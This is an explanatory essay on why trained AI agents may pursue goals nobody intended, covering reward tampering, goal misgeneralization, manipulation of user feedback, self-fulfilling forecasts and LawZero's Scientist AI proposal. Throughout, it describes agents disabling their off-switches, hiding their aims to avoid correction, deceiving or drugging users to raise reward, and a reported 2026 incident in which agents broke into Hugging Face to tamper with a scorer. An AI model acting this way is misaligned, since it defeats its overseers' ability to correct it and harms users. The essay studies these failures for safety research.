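An OaK agent that disabled its off-switch would be pursuing the reward it was given. Trained agents can also come to pursue something that nobody rewarded. To explain how, we need to distinguish reward, value and goal. The reward is the number that the designer's program calculates and sends to the agent at each step. The value is the agent's prediction of how much reward is still to come. The goal is what the agent tries to bring about, including in situations it never met in training.

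Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish that lands in a bin, and the bin always stands against a blue wall. During training, the goals "get rubbish into the bin", "take rubbish to the blue wall" and "make the reward counter go up" all lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the bin or leaves the reward counter within the robot's reach.

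### Reward as a cause of goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward over finishing the task when they can't have both. This goes against the common expectation that a very capable agent would want reward for its own sake.

His reason is that when reward arrives, the learning method makes the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations. While the robot is tidying, those computations are about rubbish, grippers and bins, so training strengthens those. It could strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had them and acted on them. Turner sees no more reason to expect early thoughts about reward than early thoughts about making the wall blue.

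By the time the robot understands that a button produces its reward, it already cares about clearing up rubbish. It can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. That outcome is bad by its current standards, so it doesn't press the button.

One objection is that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Another objection is based on theorems showing that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner replies that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

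Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. This limit excludes the kind of agent Sutton wants to build. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This could be true of a planner. Suppose the robot's transition model correctly predicts that holding down the button gives a reward of 1 at every step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that plan is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while binning a piece of rubbish every ten steps is worth about 10. A planner that compares these numbers will choose the button even if it has never pressed it.

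Turner's argument is also weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen thoughts about reward that the models already have. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

An agent's goal can also keep changing. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once training stops, an agent only acts on the goals it has acquired, whereas an agent that never stops learning acts on goals and acquires them at the same time. Reward would therefore keep correcting an agent of Sutton's kind, but the agent would also go on acquiring goals after its designers had finished testing it.

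### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed experimentally that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a different goal.

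*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a script that just cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

This agent's reward, value and goal were all different. It was rewarded for getting the coin, but Langosco and colleagues found that its value function had learned to respond to a location, the end of the level, while its policy had learned to go right. Goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, which is their best evidence that more varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find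 it anywhere. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of training mazes, and the return in each maze is between 0 and 1. The average return of an agent that always goes to the corner is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can stop with this agent, which will fail in nearly every maze if people later put the cheese elsewhere.

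Their remedy is to have a second program choose the training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program keeps moving it away from the corner, and the average shortfall rises from 0.01 to as much as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within 0.02 of the best result under this test is also within 0.02 of the best return in any mixture of the same mazes. In their gridworlds, existing methods of this type resisted misgeneralization better than ordinary training, though not always. The proof assumes that designers can train the agent in the situations that matter and give it a correct reward there. This is hard to do for an agent that learns during a single life in the real world, especially if the situation is an opportunity to take control from people.

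### Which goals an agent acquires

Brown and Young (2026) report the most systematic of these experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most agents a second time with another shape or colour. Finally, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs.

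The agents acquired fairly consistent preferences that nobody had specified, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Those preferences depended on the order of training. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This resembles Kamin's finding that what rats had learned about one signal kept them from learning about a second. Inspired by Rescorla's theory of such learning, Brown and Young built a model with only a few parameters that predicts an agent's preferences well from its training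 history.

In the mazes behind these results, the second stage contained only the new goal, so agents lost no reward by continuing to value the old one. A lifelong learner could keep an old preference until it reduced its reward, and might then lose it.

Small differences in the set-up can change which feature an agent values. Brown and Young's agents generalized more by shape than by colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

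### The reward plan in "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

David Silver and Sutton proposed a way to steer general agents in their 2025 book chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes the proposal at length before criticizing it. Silver and Sutton start from the many quantities an agent connected to the world can measure, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and heart rate. An agent could take any one of these as its reward, but then users couldn't steer it towards their own goals.

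They therefore suggest using a neural network to calculate the reward. The network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number. If a user asks for help with fitness, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust how the network selects and combines the measurements. The agent could then learn from a large amount of measured data and only a little human feedback.

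This fits the reward hypothesis, because the agent still maximizes one number. Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that one could treat the user's feedback as the overall reward and the measured signals as a reward the agent constructs to get good feedback. In a podcast, Silver said that such a system would detect when it began causing distress and change its combination of signals. He said he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

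### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes works on the alignment of agents that combine reinforcement learning with a model of the world. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably work this way, but thinks their plan would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die.

An agent can raise a user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise. It can improve an exam result by bribing the examiner. Suppose the reward is the number of steps in thousands plus twice the hours of sleep. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for 7 hours produces a reward of 8 + 14 = 22. If the tracker is attached to a paint shaker and records 60,000 steps, the same amount of sleep gives a reward of 60 + 14 = 74.

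The user would complain, and the learned network might then ignore steps and count only sleep. The agent could then raise its reward from 14 to 32 by keeping the user drugged for 16 hours a day. Byrnes replies that adjusting the reward does not help if every reward within the network's range leads to dangerous behaviour when a capable agent maximizes it.

The feedback can be manipulated in a similar way. If user satisfaction counts toward the reward, the agent has an incentive to pressure, deceive or alter users so that they report more of it. Treating human feedback as the overall reward, as the footnote suggests, makes this incentive more direct. Silver's agent that responds to distress could also reduce distress signals by preventing people from sending them.

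Byrnes next argues that an agent's values can differ from its reward. A planner judges an imagined plan by its learned value function, since the real reward comes only after it acts. People who have never taken an addictive drug often refuse it because they don't want to become addicts, although the drug would be highly rewarding. Some people take medicines that make alcohol or opioids less rewarding, which changes their own reward to match what they already value. We approve of this in people, but a designer would be alarmed to find an agent doing it. Ordinary learning would correct a wrong value only after the agent acts, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself to other computers or changed its reward.

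Designers usually deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to produce impressive and profitable systems, until an agent can plan around it. An agent that foresees the correction could hide what it is trying to do. If he is right, years of successful corrections would be poor evidence that more capable agents are safe.

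Byrnes's last objection is about where kindness would come from. If you see someone queueing for ice cream, you learn what they want and what queueing leads to. Most people also feel somewhat inclined to follow the norm of queueing, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the human brain's own reward function. An agent without such drives would learn only the facts. He thinks today's language models are a partial exception, because training on human text leads them directly to behave like people. An agent that learned almost everything from its own experience would not acquire this tendency.

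### How Silver and Sutton could answer

They could point out that their agent would never stop learning. Most harmful plans start small, and users would object to being pressured long before the agent could force them to do anything. The agent would also learn from each objection, so a new situation would not stay new for long. This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice and can reverse, but it doesn't cover hidden or irreversible ones, which Byrnes cares about most.

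A stronger answer would be to collect users' feedback before the agent acts. The agent could show them a plan and take its reward from their judgement of it. A user who would report great satisfaction after being drugged would still reject a plan to drug them. This removes much of the incentive to alter people, although the agent could still describe its plan misleadingly.

Requiring people to approve an agent's plans would also mean giving up an advantage that Silver and Sutton see in experienced agents, which is that they could find effective strategies people don't understand, because people can't usefully approve a plan they don't understand. Byrnes notes that other Google DeepMind researchers, who work on a method called MONA, treat such strategies as a danger. He finds their approach too limiting and agrees that general intelligence probably needs long-term goals. He thinks a solution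 probably exists but that nobody has found it yet.

### Rewarding progress instead of results

Feedback can mislead an agent even if the user is honest and the agent does not try to influence them. When people say how satisfied they are, they often take into account what they expect to happen next. For example, a student is pleased to reach the last chapter of a textbook because they expect a good exam result. In reinforcement learning terms, the student's feedback describes value, the reward expected in the future, and a system that records it as reward is mislabelling it.

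Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved that even slightly confusing means with ends can do great damage. We can picture their example as a delivery robot that waits in a depot, where a parcel has a 1% chance of arriving at each step. When one arrives, the robot enters a stairwell, which has a reward of −1. It can then stay in the stairwell, or deliver the parcel for a reward of 100 and return to the depot. The best policy is to deliver every parcel, which gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step.

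Now suppose the learned reward is a mixture of 97% true reward and 3% value, with value measured relative to waiting in the depot:

| Situation | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairwell | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Delivery | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The stairwell has a high value because a delivery comes next. Under the learned reward, delivering parcels earns an average of about 1.00 per step, because the robot spends nearly all its time waiting in the depot. Staying in the stairwell earns 1.94 per step, so the robot stays there permanently. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. With these numbers, the result is the same whenever value makes up more than about 2% of the mixture.

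Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this likely. The agent can only rarely reach the situations people really want, and there is no limit on how long it can stay in a situation that merely leads to them. Their theorem covers only the three-situation example, but they describe a similar failure in earlier experiments with Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a reward learned from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising the early exercises because curing the patient would end its reward.

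The same confusion could affect shutdown. If people want an agent to switch off, they may approve of each step it takes towards doing so. An agent that learned to treat those steps as rewarding would have a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

Sutton has known about this danger since at least 1998, when his textbook with Andrew Barto warned designers against using reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal, a passage Marklund and colleagues quote. In his interview with Patel, Sutton explained how an agent can learn from progress without this mistake. Capturing a piece in chess raises the agent's prediction of winning, and the rise reinforces the move that caused it. Standing still on a ladder produces no further rise, so it gets no further reinforcement. The problem occurs when a reward function gives reward at every step for the high prediction itself.

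User feedback in the Era of Experience plan could easily produce such a reward function. Marklund and colleagues proved that when people compare single steps by how promising the results are, a standard method that treats their choices as reports of reward learns the value function instead. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an alternative that learns a separate reward function and value function from the same choices. This alternative would combine naturally with general value functions, which already keep predictions separate from the signals they predict. But if a reward function with 2% of the wrong component can ruin the outcome, the separation has to be very accurate.

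Sutton deliberately introduces the same confusion by adding a bonus to subtasks, but an OaK agent leaves the bonus out when it plans. A reward function learned from feedback doesn't keep such a bonus separate from the rest of the reward.

### People and institutions that respond

An agent with the right goal can still do harm if its knowledge goes out of date as soon as it acts. This can happen because other people and programs adapt to the agent. Designers usually assume that the world will behave as it did in training, and that other people and programs are just parts of it to predict. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticize this habit of treating the world as a fixed source of feedback.

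Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI agents that reserve restaurant tables. Suppose past records show that a request succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that makes three requests gets at least one table 94% of the time, and it can drop any extra bookings. Once every agent does this, restaurants see many no-shows and start to overbook, so the 60% rate no longer holds. Some diners end up without tables while other tables stand empty, even though each agent did its own job well.

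In their notation, the probability of what happens next changes from $P(s'|s,a)$ to $P_\pi(s'|s,a)$ because it depends on how others respond to the agent's policy $\pi$. They argue that the harder an agent exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it. They cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating.

The criticism by Trivedi and colleagues applies only partly to Sutton. An agent that never stops learning does not assume a fixed world, and would notice when restaurants began to overbook. But it would learn this as another fact about its environment and look for a new best response, which could make the problem worse. The measured signals in the Era of Experience plan have the same weakness, because sales, likes and exam results come from people who adapt. Trivedi and colleagues propose testing agents among others that adapt and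 designing institutions along with the agents. They give reasons to expect trouble from systems trained alone, but do not report an experiment that compares the two approaches.

### What current agents try to do

The behavior of recent agents offers some evidence about which goals reinforcement learning produces. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

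In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that they wanted this information to trick or tamper with the scorer, and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators inferred these motives from the agents' written reasoning. They relied heavily on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

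These agents were clearly pursuing a passing score, not just the ability the test was meant to measure. It is less clear whether they wanted reward itself. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents, which a simple maximizer of its own score would not do. But some of the agents that took these risks believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had less to lose. The behaviour fits a learned goal of satisfying scorers, which training could produce because satisfying a scorer usually brought reward.

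In a comment under his essay, Byrnes guessed that the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3 was a minor training problem that companies would correct very soon without new ideas. In this incident, more than a year later, agents were still trying to fool their scorers, on a much larger scale. That makes the usual cycle of testing and correction look less dependable than even Byrnes assumed, at least for this kind of behaviour.

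### Whether more knowledge helps

Predictive knowledge could help an agent acquire the intended goal. An agent that already has separate features for coins and walls can learn to value coins without valuing walls. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels with the coin in new places, without any information about reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary agent got stuck. Observations without reward can therefore help an agent recognize that its training left the goal ambiguous, though it still has to choose a goal or ask which one people meant.

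An agent's predictive knowledge also helps people correct its reward. If the agent can predict a user's distress as well as their step count, designers can include both in the reward and see in advance how a plan would affect each. An agent that could predict only step counts might injure someone without foreseeing it.

The same predictions make manipulation easier. Suppose an agent that maximizes a satisfaction score expects a 7 for honest work and knows no way to get more, so it works honestly. If it then learns that hiding its errors would bring a 9, it will hide them, even though its goal hasn't changed. Predictive knowledge also makes goal misgeneralization dangerous, because an agent that runs to the wrong end of a level does so with all the skill it learned in training.

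The effect of predictive knowledge depends on whether the agent gains it before or after its goal has settled. Early on, better features make reward training more likely to produce the intended goal. Later, predictions mostly help the agent pursue whatever it already values, including by foreseeing and avoiding correction. An OaK agent would keep building features all its life, so both effects would continue. No experiment has yet measured which is larger.

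### Sutton on alignment and succession

Sutton is much less worried than Byrnes. He told Patel that AI, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity, and he gave four reasons: no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

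He sees this as a major transition in the history of the universe, from life that copies itself without understanding how it works to designed intelligence. He thinks people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. He accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, and he says we should try to make the future good. But he thinks humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change, and he finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one prefers.

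In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat is a property of AI systems, which don't exist yet, or something people project onto them because the systems are unfamiliar. Byrnes answers that we can reason about a design before anyone builds it, as Silver and Sutton do throughout their chapter. He doesn't think Sutton wants humanity to die out, and notes that Sutton denies arguing for it. But he objects that Sutton seems to consider only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a global dictatorship, when people could also try to build systems that care about them. Such systems might be able to take everything from us but not want to, just as most working adults would never want to take everything their retired parents own.

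Patel made a similar suggestion by comparing AI systems to children, whose parents don't plan their lives in detail but do try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He accepted that general principles could make good outcomes more likely, and added one of his own, that change should be voluntary.

Sutton's four reasons concern who will have power, but don't address what the new holders of power will want. If the reasons are right, the goals that training produces matter more, because people will have fewer chances to correct them later. Sutton's principle also depends on those goals, because people can refuse a change only if the agents strong enough to impose it choose not to. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward that reliably produces agents that make that choice.

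## Predictors that are given no goal, from 2023

If nobody can write a reward that reliably produces the right goals, one option is to build a system that gets no reward. It would still learn many predictions, as Sutton wants, but people would decide how to use them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, has made the most detailed proposal of this kind. He calls it Scientist AI, after an idealized scientist who tries to explain the world and has no stake in how things turn out.

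*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI trained on reward to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear can take the fish from its trainer. A capable AI could likewise take over whatever delivers its reward. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to build an alternative. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors.

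### How a Scientist AI would learn

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The world model should propose each theory in proportion to its probability given the data:

$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto 2^{-\text{length in bits}} \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})$

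As in AIXI, shorter theories start with more weight. Suppose one theory about a new drug takes 100 bits to write down and another takes 102, so the second starts with a quarter of the first's weight. If the observed data are four times as likely under the second theory, the two end up equally probable. If the first predicts that a dose will harm 1% of patients and the second predicts 41%, the system should answer 21%, the average. Ordinary training can settle on one theory by chance, so it might produce a system that confidently answers 1%.

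No computer could average over every possible theory each time someone asks a question. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a neural network in advance on examples that the world model generates, much as AlphaGo practised on games generated from the rules of Go. They acknowledge that the methods they plan to use have so far worked only with short theories in specialized fields.

Much of the data would be text, which people write for their own purposes and which is often wrong. LawZero would therefore record who said what. For example, Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but it is true that he wrote that it does. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claims, while a Scientist AI would learn more about the people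 who make them and separately estimate how likely the claims are to be true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and others at LawZero published in 2026, sets requirements for this conversion but gives no finished algorithm. It also assumes that the system will come to use "X is true" as people mean it, even in fields where nearly all its data is about who said X.

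### Why it should have no aims

Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires the ability to affect the world, preferences about how it turns out, and intelligence. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the preferences, and limit the system's actions to giving probabilities.

They expect the system to have no preferences mainly because of how they would train it. Training starts from a network with random weights, which is very unlikely to contain a coherent goal. It then moves the network towards the correct probabilities given the data. A consistent question has only one correct probability, so the ideal system cannot choose an answer for its effects. Training also never rewards the network for what happens after it answers, which LawZero calls consequence invariance. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder to pursue a long plan.

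Recording who said what is also meant to help. A language model learns to continue human writing, including writing in which people try to preserve themselves or get their way. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating such writing could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. The Scientist AI would have to explain such behaviour without imitating it.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than the same theory without one. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable. But the system uses a large neural network to approximate the theory's predictions, and the network could contain something else even if the theory is short. They say this threat needs more research.

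### Sutton's objection

Sutton denies that a pure predictor has a substantive goal, because predicting the next word doesn't influence the words that come next. He likes the definition by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a Scientist AI would not be intelligent, no matter how much it knew.

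LawZero would agree that the predictor has no goal, and its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* calls this disinterest "a feature rather than a bug". Whether such a system counts as intelligent depends on the definition. Fornasiere and colleagues use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn, remember and reason, none of which requires a preference about outcomes.

The objection has a practical side that doesn't depend on the definition. No system can learn to predict everything, and an agent's reward helps it decide what is worth predicting. A system without reward needs some other guide. In LawZero's design, people provide it when they choose the training questions, so the predictor's usefulness depends on their purposes even if it has none of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm.

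### LawZero's safety theorem

LawZero's main formal result is about using a predictor to check its own answers before they are released. Designers specify a harmful event. For each answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the chance of that event compared with giving no answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the software withholds the answer.

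A predictor is dangerous, in the theorem's sense, if its answers raise the risk of the harmful event above a chosen limit despite this check. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$

We group predictors by the size of their training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the weights are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If at most one in a billion predictors in each group is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

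The proof takes a few lines. Showing that the two quantities are small is harder, because nobody can compute them directly. LawZero argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training gives no signal that favours harmful consequences, and that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might gradually damage the mental health of 100 users by giving each of them 100 risky replies. The predictor would have to approve all 10,000. If it wrongly approved each reply with a probability of 1%, independently, the chance of approving them all would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

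The paper gives this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If 1% of predictors had this flaw, the chance of approving everything would be close to 1%. The paper's appendix acknowledges that its argument can fail when harmful mistakes hardly affect the training error. It also proposes experiments to search for dangerous predictors. These could refute the claim that such predictors are rare but could not confirm it.

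A series of answers can also be dangerous even if each one is acceptable on its own. Suppose each answer raises the odds of a disaster by 1% and these increases compound. After 1,000 answers the odds are about 21,000 times as high, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. The paper treats safety over the whole sequence as a separate condition that designers have to establish.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built around the predictor. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That reasonably describes the ideal predictor. The theorem's assumptions concern whether a trained network would behave this way.

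LawZero has not yet published a test of a trained Scientist AI. The one experiment on its list of publications used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence and asked it which sentence that was, and the models often reached perfect accuracy. This suggests that a model might be able to detect signs of its own training, but the experiment doesn't test the Scientist AI design. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

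The first product will probably be more modest. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is to build a tool that attaches to existing models and blocks harmful behaviour. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model for the first version. Language models have already learned to imitate people, so the main reasons to expect a Scientist AI to have no aims would apply only weakly to this version.

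### Forecasts that make themselves true

Sutton's view that prediction doesn't influence what comes next stops being true once people act on the predictions. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies this case, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a predictor stable if it is the best one for the world that results from using it.

Suppose everyone trusts a system that forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a probability below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, which then has a 10% chance of failing. If it publishes 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%:

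| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Does the forecast match? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 40% | 10% | No |
| 60% | 99% | No |
| 99% | 99% | Yes |

A published forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be correct. If the developers keep adjusting the forecast to match what happens, they end up at 10% if they start at 40%, but at 99% if they start at 60%, and the bank then almost certainly fails. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable predictor if the world responds weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is well behaved, but the depositors in this example respond far too strongly to meet the first condition.

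A system trained to make its published forecasts as accurate as possible would favour the panic. The expected squared error of a correct forecast $p$ is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one. Causing the bank to fail would cut the system's expected error to about a ninth, even though nobody gave it a goal involving banks. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent in the delusion box is an extreme version of the same problem.

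Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, told a story about this in 2019, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". A company is building a machine that predicts everything. An intern points out that the machine could often give several valid predictions that lead to different futures, so something has to determine which one it gives. The inventor suggests choosing at random. The intern objects that nations may rise or fall as a result, and that the machine should choose the prediction that leads to the best future. But a machine that did so would be an agent with a goal.

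*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives an example of how far correct predictions could steer the world. A marker moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the probability the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to position 10, without anyone being able to detect it from the accuracy of the forecasts, by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

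Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this kind of steering. Left and right are mirror images here, so a predictor that is itself consequence-invariant has to treat them alike. If it publishes 75% at position −5, it must publish 25% at position 5, so it can't keep pushing the marker towards 10. It could still push the marker towards 0, because that pattern is the same in the mirror. The protection also depends on the possible futures being interchangeable. A bank's failure and its survival are not, so this argument wouldn't prevent the predictor from favouring one of them.

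### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

To remedy this, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that developers randomly erase a small share of the answers before anyone can read them, and score only the erased ones. When nobody reads the forecast about the bank, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. Forecasting 10% then has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with about 0.88 for forecasting 99%, so the system can no longer improve its score by causing a panic.

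The resulting forecasts describe a world in which nobody read them. This is fine for a flood warning, which should tell officials what will happen if they do nothing, but less helpful for someone who wants to know what will happen after the warning comes out. Learning is also slow, because if the device erases one answer in a hundred, the developers can't use the other 99 for training.

The method can fail if several copies of the system are running. When the device erases one copy's forecast, depositors may ask another copy. If every copy forecasts 99%, the depositors panic anyway, and the developers score the erased forecast as accurate. To prevent this, the device would have to erase all the copies' answers to the same question.

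LawZero separates the predictor further from the effects of its answers by training it on a fixed set of records. To take those effects into account, the surrounding software asks what would happen if it published a given number $q$, and looks for a $q$ that satisfies

$q = Q(\text{event} \mid \text{context},\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q))$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, and "do" means that the software calculates this estimate as if someone had published $q$, regardless of what the predictor would have output. For the bank, both 10% and 99% satisfy the equation. The software then chooses between them using a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

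This also answers the intern in Demski's story. Something still has to choose between the two futures, but people write down the rule for choosing, so it isn't an accidental result of training.

Developers would also have to avoid choosing between versions of the predictor by the accuracy of their published forecasts, because that would select for forecasts that made themselves true. Suppose one version forecast 10% for each of a hundred banks and another forecast 99%. Both were right about the chances, but the second has the better record because it caused a hundred panics. A company would find it hard to ignore such a record, especially if customers were comparing its product with a competitor's.

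### Predictions of what an agent would write

A predictor can also produce dangerous text because it is predicting what someone dangerous would write. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues treated language models as predictors and asked how to use them safely. You might get help with a hard problem by giving the model the beginning of an expert's paper and letting it predict the rest. But the prediction also depends on who the author is likely to be.

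Suppose the document is dated 2040 and begins with a brilliant idea. Before processing the idea, the model assigns a probability of 95% to a human author and 5% to an AI author. It estimates that one in a thousand human authors could have had the idea, and half of AI authors. The weights are then 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 for a human and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for an AI, which gives a probability of about 96% that the author is an AI. If the model also predicts that many AI systems of 2040 will be deceptive, an accurate continuation may well be deceptive. The model's output could then serve the predicted author's goal, even though the model has no goal itself.

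Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for work that humans could plausibly have done, and adding details that make an AI author unlikely, such as an early date. This becomes harder as people ask for more impressive work. The Scientist AI avoids part of the problem because it estimates whether a statement is true rather than continuing a document. A user could bring the problem back by asking what an expert would do next, so Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should block questions about how agents behave.

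### The predictor inside a decision loop

People will want to act on the predictions, and a short program could do so automatically. For a delivery robot, the program could list the possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to get the parcel delivered, and carry out the one with the highest probability. *AI Safety* places the design's agency outside the predictor, in software that receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions.

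*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that a predictor combined with a program that uses its estimates to choose actions is an agent. Suppose the predictor estimates a 90% chance of delivery if the robot leaves its off-switch alone, and 97% if the robot disables it. Even if both estimates are correct and the predictor has no preference between the two actions, the program will disable the switch because that makes delivery more likely.

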